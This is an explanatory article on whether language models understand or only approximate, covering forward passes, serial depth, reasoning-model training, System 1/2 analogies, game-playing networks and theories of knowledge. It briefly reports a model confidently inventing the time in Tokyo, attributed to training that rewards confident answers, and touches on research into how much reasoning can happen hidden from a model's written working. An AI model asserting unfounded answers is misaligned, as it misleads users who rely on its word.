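# Do large language models understand, or only approximate? Single forward passes and reasoning models

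## What happens in one pass through a language model, and what does a reasoning model add?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the probabilities fit a very large body of writing. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether these models understand anything or only approximate what someone who understood would write.

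A language model produces each word in one pass through a fixed stack of processing steps. Some people hold that a single pass can produce only a plausible guess with no knowledge behind it. They think reasoning models differ because they write out their working before they answer, which spreads a problem over many passes. Judging that claim requires a fairly precise idea of what a pass is and what carries over from one pass to the next.

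### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Text goes in as tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the starting vector at position *i* as the sum WE(*w*) + PE(*i*). The first term depends only on which token it is, and the second only on its position. Without the position term, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would go in as the same three vectors.

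The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a couple of dozen in a small model and around a hundred in a large one. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward step processes each position separately.

For attention, the layer multiplies every vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it scores each position *j* by multiplying the query at *i* and the key at *j* entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Position *i* then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For example, if only three positions mattered for the word "it" in "the cup broke when it fell", with a score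 of 2 for "cup" and 0 for the other two, the weights would be about 79% for "cup" and just under 11% for each of the others, so most of what is added to the vector at "it" would come from "cup". A layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their results to the existing vector.

The feed-forward step is simpler. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces every negative number with zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds another constant. The layer adds this result to the vector too. Because both steps add to the vector instead of overwriting it, results accumulate in it as it passes through the layers.

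Chat models also use a mask, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

After the final layer, the model converts only the vector at the last position into one score for each token in its vocabulary, then applies softmax again to turn these scores into probabilities for the next token. That completes one forward pass. The surrounding software chooses a token in a separate step. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random, usually after discarding the unlikely candidates. (Top-K sampling, for example, keeps only the K most probable.) Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the forward computation is deterministic, so when the same question gets two different answers, the difference normally comes from the random draw.

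The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's weights stay fixed, so the only difference between one pass and the next is that the input is one token longer.

### How many passes an answer takes

Writing a 300-token chat reply therefore takes about 300 passes, whether or not a reasoning model writes it. This makes the common claim that an ordinary chatbot answers in one pass and a reasoning model in many literally false. Even Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude, uses "in a single pass" loosely, to mean with "no scratch work, no checking". Models can answer this way, but "single pass" is the wrong name for it.

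The same page illustrates the difference with the task of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Euclid's method takes three divisions: 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly seven times 21. The answer is 21. A model that writes these lines first has both remainders in its input when it gives the answer, so the last pass does little more than copy a number. A model that answers directly has to get from 1071 and 462 to 21 without any intermediate results in the text.

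The reply "The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21" is still a direct answer in this sense. The model makes a dozen or more passes before it reaches the number, but the words they produce only repeat the question. An ordinary chat model, asked to show its steps, will often write out the divisions without special training. The important distinction is whether a model writes out its working before it answers, and the same model can do either.

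### Counting the steps that must happen in sequence

Written working helps because only a limited number of steps can build on one another within a single pass. In a model with *L* layers, a vector coming out of layer 5, for example, depends on vectors from layer 4, at the same position or earlier ones. Those depend on vectors from layer 3, and so on down to the input. Each link in this chain goes up exactly one layer, so the longest possible chain has *L* links. This number, the serial depth, is the most layer-steps that can build on one another before the first token of a direct answer appears.

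A longer prompt adds positions, which the model processes in parallel, so it does not lengthen the chain of sequential steps. An 80-layer model reading a 10,000-token prompt applies a layer to a position 800,000 times, but no result depends on more than 80 of those applications in a row. If each step of a problem needs the result of the previous one, all the steps have to fit within those 80 layers.

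Writing a token removes that limit on sequential steps. The top layer's output is turned into a token, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass, so the computation can continue through another *L* layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) centres on the point that, in a transformer, information can get from later layers to earlier ones only through the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back. With *T* tokens, the model can perform at most about *L* × *T* steps in sequence. For 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 80,000 steps, compared with 80 for an answer given at once. Theorists have also proved that transformers with a chain of thought can solve problems that transformers without one cannot.

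*L* × *T* is a generous upper limit, though, because 300 tokens of pleasantries have the same formal depth as 300 tokens of algebra. The chain is useful only if each token records something that a later pass needs, and a token can carry very little information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, so all 1,000 tokens of the worked example convey at most about 17,000. A single vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each, a realistic width for an 80-layer model, can hold 131,072 bits.

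The next pass can use more than the latest token. Its attention heads also draw on the vectors from earlier positions, and in practice the software stores the keys and values for those positions to avoid recomputing them. When layer 40 processes a new token, it can use the output of layer 39 at every earlier position, but it can use what layer 80 computed there only through the tokens the model produced. Intermediate results can therefore pass directly to the same or higher layers at later positions, but they reach the early layers again only through the output tokens, which carry much less information.

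Counting layers is a rough measure because "layer" has no strict definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask whether a normalisation step should count as a layer, and whether attention should count as "deeper" than a plain multiplication. They instead measure depth in elementary operations with at most two inputs each. Adding eight numbers then has a depth of three, with four sums of pairs, then two sums of those, then one final sum. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, has a depth of at most 11,662 by this count when its context window is full. Prompt length accounts for only 340 of that, because depth grows with the logarithm of the length.

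In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) start from a slightly different set of elementary operations and calculate the depth of one pass through a standard transformer as roughly *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of the vectors and *S* the number of tokens in the input. For 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, that gives 6,320 at an input of 1,024 tokens and 6,880 at 131,072 tokens, so a prompt 128 times as long adds about 9%. The rule that prompt length makes no difference is therefore slightly wrong, but the error doesn't affect the argument. When Sheffield and colleagues applied their measure to open models, depth followed the number of layers closely, with a few exceptions. It had risen only slowly over recent years, and developers have obtained extra depth by having models write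 more.

A model can also take more steps in sequence by reusing its layers. In a looped transformer, the vectors go through the same layers more than once before a token comes out. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer-steps per pass. Another, ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, runs 48 layers four times, for 192. For such models, *L* has to count layer-steps rather than distinct layers. The press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops part of its stack. Raschka thinks this is highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did state that the depth of its leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. That does not settle how much deeper Astra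 is than the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Even a threefold increase is small compared with a thousand tokens of reasoning, which multiply the number of steps in sequence by about a thousand.

### From prompting to training

Researchers first got models to write out their working by asking for it in the prompt. In 2022 a group at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which puts a few examples with step-by-step solutions before a question. Large models then wrote out steps for the new question too, and reached the right answer more often. Later that year another group got a similar effect by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step". Neither method changed the weights. The models' training data included many worked solutions, so they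 could continue in that style, but nothing in their training had favoured steps that led to a correct result over steps that only looked correct.

Reasoning models are trained on the working itself, the steps a model writes before its final answer. An early approach was to show a model solutions written by people, which is expensive. A cheaper method has the model generate many solutions, discards those that end in a wrong answer, and trains the model on the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or pieces of code. A correct final answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of rewarded attempts more probable, and repeats this over a very large number of problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version in which the model makes several attempts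 at the same problem and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If four attempts out of sixteen succeed, the procedure makes the tokens of those four more probable and those of the other twelve less probable.

Developers can grade each step of a model's solution as well as the result. For a 2023 study, OpenAI collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in 75,000 solutions, with graders stopping at the first mistake. A second model can learn from such judgements to do the grading. DeepSeek instead trained its reasoning model with a simple reward for the outcome. With such a reward, nobody prescribes how the model should reach its answer. Training raises the probability of any text that makes a correct answer more likely, including text in which the model checks a result and discards it.

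Raschka illustrates the effect with a puzzle that asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model tries 5 and 5, writes that the product is 25, and moves on to 3 and 7, which pass both tests. It cannot erase the first attempt, because every token stays in the input, but this also means later passes can take the failed check into account. If the model had answered directly, it would have had nowhere to record a failed check before giving its answer.

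OpenAI released the first widely used model trained in this way, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the full o1 that December. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which performed comparably at lower cost. A month later OpenAI described its new GPT-4.5 as its last model without a chain of thought. The architecture had not changed. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, its ordinary chat model, and R1 has the same layers as V3 and also produces one token per pass. This complicates the claim that single passes only guess while reasoning models reason. Every line of a reasoning model's working comes from single passes, so either those passes can do more than guess, or a long series of guesses, each building on the last, can amount to reasoning.

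By the end of 2026 the leading models normally reason in writing, though how much they write varies with the task. Anthropic turns written reasoning on by default in Claude 5 and all later models, while most Claude 4 models needed a setting to enable it. According to Anthropic, it is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and developers cannot turn it off in Claude Opus 5.5 either. Even when reasoning is on, the model determines how much it writes and may answer a simple request directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting without reasoning, but *Using GPT-6*, also from OpenAI, lists one for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

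Users mostly do not get to read the reasoning text. OpenAI has hidden most of it since o1. Anthropic returns either nothing or a summary written by a different model, and charges for the full number of tokens in both cases. A two-line reply may take several thousand passes to produce.

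## Why is a single pass compared to a gut reaction?

The comparison is older than reasoning models. It draws on a distinction many psychologists make between fast, automatic thinking, called System 1, and slow, deliberate thinking, called System 2. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the two names in 2000, and Daniel Kahneman made them famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. For example, most people know the answer to 2 + 2 immediately but have to work out 38 × 27, and would want paper to do it.

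In his general-audience talk *Intro to Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) said that current models had only System 1. Seven Mental's online guide *System 1 vs System 2* quotes him as saying that a model goes "chunk chunk chunk" like a train on rails. Each token takes about the same amount of computation, however hard the problem is. Karpathy treated System 2 as something developers might add later.

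*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a preprint by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, says that language models "are System 1 thinkers", at least on the surface. The journal version, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), says more cautiously that they "seem to be". The researchers' argument is that a model computes each word automatically and in one direction, with no built-in way to go back and re-examine an assumption. Kosinski told Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, that all such models can do is "intuit the next word in a sentence". But the three researchers also wrote that a model can use its own text as a notepad, and that a series of intuitive steps can then add up to something resembling System 2.

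### The argument in five premises

Remarks like these suggest an argument that goes further than any of these people did:

1. A forward pass takes the same effort however hard the question is.
2. A process with fixed effort can only match a question to patterns from its training.
3. Its output is therefore an approximation of the right answer.
4. An approximation is not knowledge.
5. Reasoning models escape this limit because they deliberate.

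Kosinski, for one, would reject the conclusion. He told Reese that if a person did what these models do, we would call it understanding.

The amount of computation per token is nearly fixed, but how many layers a token needs before its prediction settles varies with difficulty. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compared the next-token probabilities at intermediate layers of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with those at its 36th and last layer. Predictions for words like "and" and "is" often settled early, while predictions for the answer itself and for what came after a plus or equals sign kept changing until much deeper layers. According to the paper, the proportion of late-settling tokens in a response also tracked correct answers far more reliably than the response's length did.

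The inference from fixed effort to pattern matching is much weaker. The multiplication circuit in a computer's processor can go through the same fixed sequence of steps for 3 × 4 as for 48,611 × 90,377, and it gets both exactly right. The fixed number of steps limits how large a problem the circuit can handle, but within that limit it can be exact. Whether a language model matches patterns or calculates depends on what training has put into its weights, so the relevant evidence comes from looking inside models and from giving them unfamiliar problems to answer directly. Some of this evidence suggests that models do more than match patterns. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication, on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, of an Anthropic paper's core claims, including the claim that a model stores some intermediate variables in a "cognitive space" during a single pass.

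Whether an approximation can be knowledge is a question for philosophers, but they can't answer it until someone defines "approximation". The claim that reasoning models deliberate is partly mathematical, because theorists can prove what additional passes make possible. It is also partly experimental, because researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer by changing or deleting lines and seeing whether the answer changes.

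### Three meanings of "approximation"

"Approximate" can refer to the form of a model's output, which is a set of probabilities rather than a single answer. Reasoning models also produce each token of their chain of thought this way, so if probabilistic output ruled out knowledge, reasoning models would lack it too. The form of the output also shows little about how the model computed it. A program could add two numbers exactly and then report its result as 99% on the right digit and 1% spread across the others.

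A method can also be only approximately right. A common heuristic for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is to double the number and add 30. It gives the correct answer, 50, for 10 degrees, but for 20 degrees it gives 70 instead of 68. Taking an hour to apply it would not make that answer more accurate.

Lack of time is a different problem. A chess player with ten seconds left may examine two moves and play the better one. Looking ahead and comparing moves is a sound method, but the player has to cut it short. With ten more minutes, the same player would usually find a better move.

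The argument moves between these meanings. A model certainly outputs probabilities, but that has little to do with knowledge. It is more plausible that a nearly right method falls short of knowledge, although an engineer who takes pi to be 3.14 surely knows roughly how much fence a round field needs. Even so, someone would have to show that the model's method is only nearly right, and the fact that it outputs probabilities doesn't show this. The comparison with a gut reaction also suggests haste, but nothing cuts a forward pass short. The constraint applies earlier, when training has to find a method that fits into the model's layers. That method might be exact for small problems, and for larger ones it might be a heuristic or fail altogether.

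### Doubts about the two systems

Psychologists don't agree that human thinking divides into two systems. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that the division groups together properties that need not occur together. System 1 is supposed to be unintentional, unconscious, efficient and hard to control, and System 2 is supposed to be the opposite in every respect. But an experienced driver changes gear intentionally and with almost no effort, which combines a property of each system. If these properties can occur separately in people, knowing that a forward pass is quick and automatic doesn't tell us whether it is also crude or prone to bias.

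Wim De Neys has challenged the related assumption that intuition produces the mistakes and deliberation corrects them. He and Bence Bago tested this in 2019 with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but the correct answer is five. People had to give a first answer under time pressure while also holding something in memory, and could then think for as long as they liked. Those whose final answer was five cents had often given that answer at first. De Neys also asks how people would know when to start deliberating if intuition produced only one answer. He suggests that it often produces competing answers, and that the conflict between them prompts people to think further.

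The label may also carry a judgement that has little to do with accuracy. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* found that people rated deliberation above intuition on complex reasoning tasks, and that information about accuracy weakened this preference only slightly. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 gave very similar ratings, probably because the preference is common in the text they learned from. Someone who hears that a model "only intuits" may therefore think less of its answers before checking any of them.

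Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, treated the two systems as ends of a scale. They collected 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and a deliberate one, and trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to favour one style or the other. The models trained towards System 2 did better at arithmetic and at puzzles with symbols, and those trained towards System 1 did better at common-sense questions. Accuracy shifted steadily between these two extremes as the researchers changed the mix of training examples. However, the experiment provides little evidence about single passes, because its labels describe a style of writing. After the researchers had evened out the lengths, both kinds of answer averaged between 82 and 84 tokens, so even a "System 1" answer took more than 80 passes to write on average.

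Douglas Summers-Stay, an AI researcher, isn't sure that turning off a model's reasoning mode meaningfully restricts it to a single pass, since the model may still work through the problem in its answer. He questions whether it matters much if that text sits between special thinking markers. He would rather see a test in which the first token has to be the answer, since that would show how much thinking a model can do in one step.

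### The cognitive reflection experiments

Hagendorff and colleagues ran a partial version of such a test. They gave 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, two kinds of trick question. One was the cognitive reflection test, a set of short sums with a tempting wrong answer, of which the bat-and-ball puzzle is the best known. Another type of problem in the test involves doubling. If the number of bats in a cave doubles every day and they fill it after 60 days, the cave was half full after 59, but many people halve 60 and say 30. The researchers used 150 new versions of these problems, 50 of each of three types, to make it less likely that the models had seen them in training. They sorted the answers into correct answers, intuitive but wrong answers, and other wrong answers.

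| Who answered, and how | Correct | Fell for the trap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told to give only a short answer | 88% | 10% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. GPT-1 replied "a lot" to the question about the cave. Larger models began to fall for the traps, and the larger versions of GPT-3 did so more often than people. The comparison with System 1 works well up to this point, but the pattern broke with ChatGPT. Both versions usually wrote out their steps without being told to. These written steps explain little of the change, because when the researchers prevented them, ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell by only a few points and ChatGPT-3.5's didn't change significantly. Even then, ChatGPT-4 was right more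 than twice as often as people.

It isn't clear what method produced those direct answers. The researchers also gave GPT-3-davinci-003 solved examples before each question. On puzzles of the form "if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets?", two examples raised its accuracy from 2% to 92%, but these can be solved by repeating the number of hours. On the doubling puzzles, which can be solved by subtracting one, seven examples raised it from 12% to 92%. On the bat-and-ball type, which can be solved by halving the difference between the two prices in the puzzle, 30 examples raised it from 0% to 78%. Each rule always works on its type of puzzle, so a high score doesn't show whether a model grasps exponential growth or has only learned to subtract one. Hagendorff and colleagues think ChatGPT's training data probably included enough similar puzzles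 for it to answer them intuitively.

The other trick questions are harder to explain in this way because they have much less in common with one another. Each contains a false assumption. One asks where on their bodies whales have their gills, and another asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. GPT-3-davinci-003 identified the error in 18% of 50 such questions, ChatGPT-3.5 in 74%, ChatGPT-4 in 88%, and people in 26%. According to the preprint, the ChatGPT models did this mostly without a chain of thought. Telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to check the question for invalid assumptions raised its score to 54%, so it had often had the relevant fact and failed to use it.

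One step in the study's reasoning assumes what the comparison was supposed to establish. When people fall for the trap in a question, they may have thought carefully and still gone wrong. The researchers argue that when models fall for it, the answer can only come from a process like System 1, because models have no machinery for anything else. The answers show only that some models made the same mistakes as people.

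Later tests with other tasks and models found even that similarity to be inconsistent. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, from 2024, found that most of the models' incorrect answers did not come from a known human bias. Even GPT-3.5, which gave human-like biased answers most often, did so in only 21.7% of cases. In 2026, *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. When judging how common certain words are, the models showed signs of the availability heuristic, the human habit of judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind. But on a logic task that most people get wrong because they look only for confirming evidence, the models were more accurate than the human control group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian.

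### A first answer and a second one in the same pass

Hu and Franke (2024), in *Deep and Shallow Thinking in a Single Forward Pass*, looked for signs that a forward pass is more complicated than a gut reaction, which one might expect to head for a single answer from the start. They gave models cognitive reflection tasks without letting them write any steps. Before the task they put contrasting statements, for example about personality or the physical or social situation, meant to encourage either deeper or shallower thinking. They found suggestive evidence that these statements shifted the models' preference between the correct answer and the tempting one. They then used the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as though it came from the last layer. In the early layers the tempting answer tended to be more probable, even when the model ended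 up preferring the correct one.

This was a small exploratory study. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) followed it with tests of 18 language models, ranging from 124 million to 405 billion weights, on a wider set of tasks. One task was to name the capital of a state or country. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much bigger and comes to mind more easily. France's capital is also its biggest city, so there is little temptation to answer Marseille.

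At every layer, the researchers subtracted the log probability of the tempting answer, Chicago, from that of the correct one. A negative difference means that Chicago is more probable. If the difference never falls below zero, the "change of mind" score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the final difference, capped at zero, minus the lowest difference at any layer. For example, if the difference falls to −3 halfway through the layers and ends at +2, the score is 0 − (−3) = 3. If the difference stays at −3 throughout, the score is 0 because the model never moves away from Chicago.

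Scores on the capitals were higher where there was a tempting wrong answer, but the models differed considerably. The smallest, GPT-2, favoured the tempting city at every layer. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized open model, favoured it in the middle layers and then switched to the capital. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the capital throughout. Hu and colleagues also recorded people's keystrokes as they typed answers to the same questions. The models' processing across layers helped predict people's accuracy and signs of hesitation, beyond what the models' final probabilities could.

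A whole pass is hard to equate with System 1, because in some models a tempting answer leads for a while and then loses within the same pass. That looks more like De Neys's competing intuitions than a single reflex. But calling the later layers deliberation would be a mistake. The change-of-mind score showed the expected pattern on recall of facts, where people hardly need to deliberate, but not on logical syllogisms, where a conclusion's believability can conflict with its validity. The method is also limited because the last layer's conversion may not decode intermediate vectors properly, though a second technique that adjusts for this gave similar results on the models for which it was available.

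### Go and chess with and without search

Intuition and deliberation are hard to separate in language models, because the models do both by producing text. Board-game programs use a different component for each. A neural network suggests a move from the current position, and a search procedure tries out moves and replies. With the search switched off, the program has only the network's immediate suggestion, which corresponds to intuition.

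The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The network is not a transformer, but it also has a fixed number of layers. To choose a move, the program searches by running many simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network once on that position, and uses the result to update the average score of the moves that led there. The program then generally plays the move it has explored most.

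AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about 75% of games. By the same formula, a gap of 2,130 points would mean that the network alone wins roughly one game in 200,000, although the formula is unreliable for gaps this large. During training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds. At that rate, five seconds would allow 20,000 simulations, but the actual number was probably lower because the final network was twice as deep.

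Yet the network on its own rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. AlphaGo Fan used search and, in this tournament, ran on 176 graphics processors. An 89-point gap corresponds to the network winning more than a third of their games.

The network's strength also came from search. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and after each round Silver and colleagues adjusted the network so that its first guess came closer to the result of the search. Better first guesses made the next search better, and the network then learned from that search too. A single pass through the finished network therefore draws on searches from millions of games. Human experts acquire some of their intuition in a similar way, by working through problems slowly many times until they no longer need to.

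In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did something similar in chess. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. This produced 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They trained a 16-layer transformer, the same kind of architecture that language models use, to predict the estimates directly. To choose a move, the transformer scores each legal option in a separate pass, which takes about 30 passes in an average position. It plays the move with the highest score. No pass uses the result of another, so the serial depth is still that of one pass.

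| Program | Search during play | Elo in the researchers' tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, network that suggests moves | none | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, network that scores positions | none | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, complete | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, network that suggests moves | none | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, network that scores positions | none | 2,418 | 95.9% |
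| Leela Chess Zero, complete | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| The 16-layer transformer | none | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. It reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. Memory can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, and almost every game of chess soon reaches a position nobody has played before.

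The rating needs some qualification. The transformer reached only 2,299 against other programs online, and fast games also force human opponents to rely on intuition. The transformer also had a little help from Stockfish. When its five best moves all looked almost certain to win, the researchers checked this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation matched, played Stockfish's top move.

Later networks need less help. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a 15-layer transformer from the Leela project that plays at grandmaster level using only the moves it suggests, with one pass per move. It won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another Leela network that can recognise a fortress, a position where the side with fewer pieces can hold out indefinitely.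 Programs that rely on search often misjudge fortresses because, however far they look ahead, the other side still has more pieces. In the paper's example, the network finds the only drawing move and correctly rates the position as a draw.

Ruoss and colleagues call their transformer an approximation of Stockfish, and its method is only nearly right. But Stockfish, the strongest deliberate chess player in the world, also approximates. It had 50 milliseconds to estimate the value of each move, and no program can search chess to the end from an ordinary position, so it had to take shortcuts. Being approximate is therefore not enough to make something a gut reaction.

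In both games, search still made every network stronger. In the chess tournament, 400 simulations added 566 points to Leela's move-suggesting network and 693 to AlphaZero's. Search can show that an attractive move loses to a particular reply, even if no pattern in the training data would have revealed this. The occasional tactical mistakes that a chess master noticed in the transformer's games are errors of this kind.

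The chess model also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning, a weakness that had less to do with the quality of its first impressions. In one game a smaller version, with 9 million weights instead of 270 million, could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that needed five. It rated both lines as certain wins, so its ratings did not favor the faster one. On the next move its input was only the new position, with no record of its earlier plan, so it could switch to a different plan, and then to another. A short written note of the plan, carried from one move to the next, would have given it something to follow.

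## What would it take for a model to know or understand something?

Someone who says the chess transformer knows chess could mean that it knows certain facts, such as that a particular move loses. They could also mean that it knows how to play, or that it understands the game, which would include grasping why the move loses and whether it would still lose if the king stood one square to the left. People often have one of these without the others. Most adults know how to ride a bicycle, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) points out, they are often badly wrong about how the pedals drive it forward. And someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid without understanding why acid has that effect.

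According to the argument about single passes, a direct answer contains no knowledge. People who accept this argument usually also deny that the model understands. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, traces such disputes to older disagreements about the nature of language and thought. Through those disagreements, philosophers have developed fairly exact conditions for knowledge and somewhat looser ones for understanding.

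### Justified true belief

On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The last condition rules out lucky guesses. When a model answers that the capital of Illinois is Springfield, the answer is clearly true, but it is much less clear whether the model believes it or what its justification would be. A person could point to an atlas or a geography lesson, while a model that answers directly has only what training left in its weights. Still, one could reasonably count the texts that shaped those weights as its evidence.

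DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that language models lack justification for what they say. In one of the paper's examples, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model answered 3:47 pm, although it had no access to a clock, and took this back when the user objected. Even if the answer had been right, the model would not have known it. DeVilling blames training in which human raters reward confident, complete answers whether or not they are true. But current training also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards correctness directly. The Tokyo case also differs from the Illinois one, because a model can't learn the current time from training text, whereas the capital of Illinois appears in a great deal of it.

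In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too, so his belief is justified but true only by luck. Cohen and Comesaña (2013) discuss a dissenting view from Timothy Williamson. If Williamson is right about what justification is, cases like this don't refute the view that knowledge is justified true belief, though both sides can agree that Smith didn't know.

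Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, ran a test that comes close to a Gettier case. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, questions with various kinds of supporting text, and asked for an answer and a level of confidence. For some arithmetic word problems, the supporting text was a solution with faulty reasoning that still ended in the right number. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer to 84% of these, with an average confidence of 99%, almost the same as when the solution was sound. A right answer that rests on a bad argument is right only by luck, yet an accuracy score counts it in full. GPT-4o was warier:

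| What GPT-4o had to answer | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, no supporting text | 94% | 92% |
| Word problems, no supporting text | 24% | 92% |
| Word problems with a sound solution | 97% | 99% |
| Word problems with a faulty solution that ends in the right number | 54% | 83% |

### Reliable processes

Many philosophers responded to Gettier by looking at where a belief comes from. According to reliabilism, a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know the process is reliable and can't describe it. The standard example is the chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex very accurately but can't say how.

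Reliabilism suits language models better than any other theory of knowledge, because it requires little more than a good track record. But it doesn't specify which track record counts. GPT-4o answered both sets of questions in the table directly, and it was right about trivia 94% of the time but about word problems only 24% of the time. So we can't usefully ask whether GPT-4o's direct answers in general come from a reliable process, only whether its direct answers to a certain kind of question do. (Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it arises for human perception and memory too.) A reliabilist should expect a single forward pass to produce knowledge on some subjects but not others, which contradicts the blanket claim that it never does.

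GPT-4o's confidence was also just as high for its answers to the word problems as for its answers to the trivia, so users could not use it to tell which answers to trust. A reliabilist can still say that GPT-4o knows the trivia, but a philosopher who thinks that a knower must have some sense of their own reliability would be less willing to say so.

### Seeing how things hang together

A person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, without knowing what causes rain or when it will stop. Understanding also involves grasping how things are connected. *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (Grimm, 2014) argues that when we understand something, we primarily grasp the actual causal relationships in the world, or more broadly the relationships that determine what would happen if things were different, rather than a set of propositions. A mechanic who understands engines can therefore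 make sense of an engine she has never seen, and can predict which other parts a change to one part will affect.

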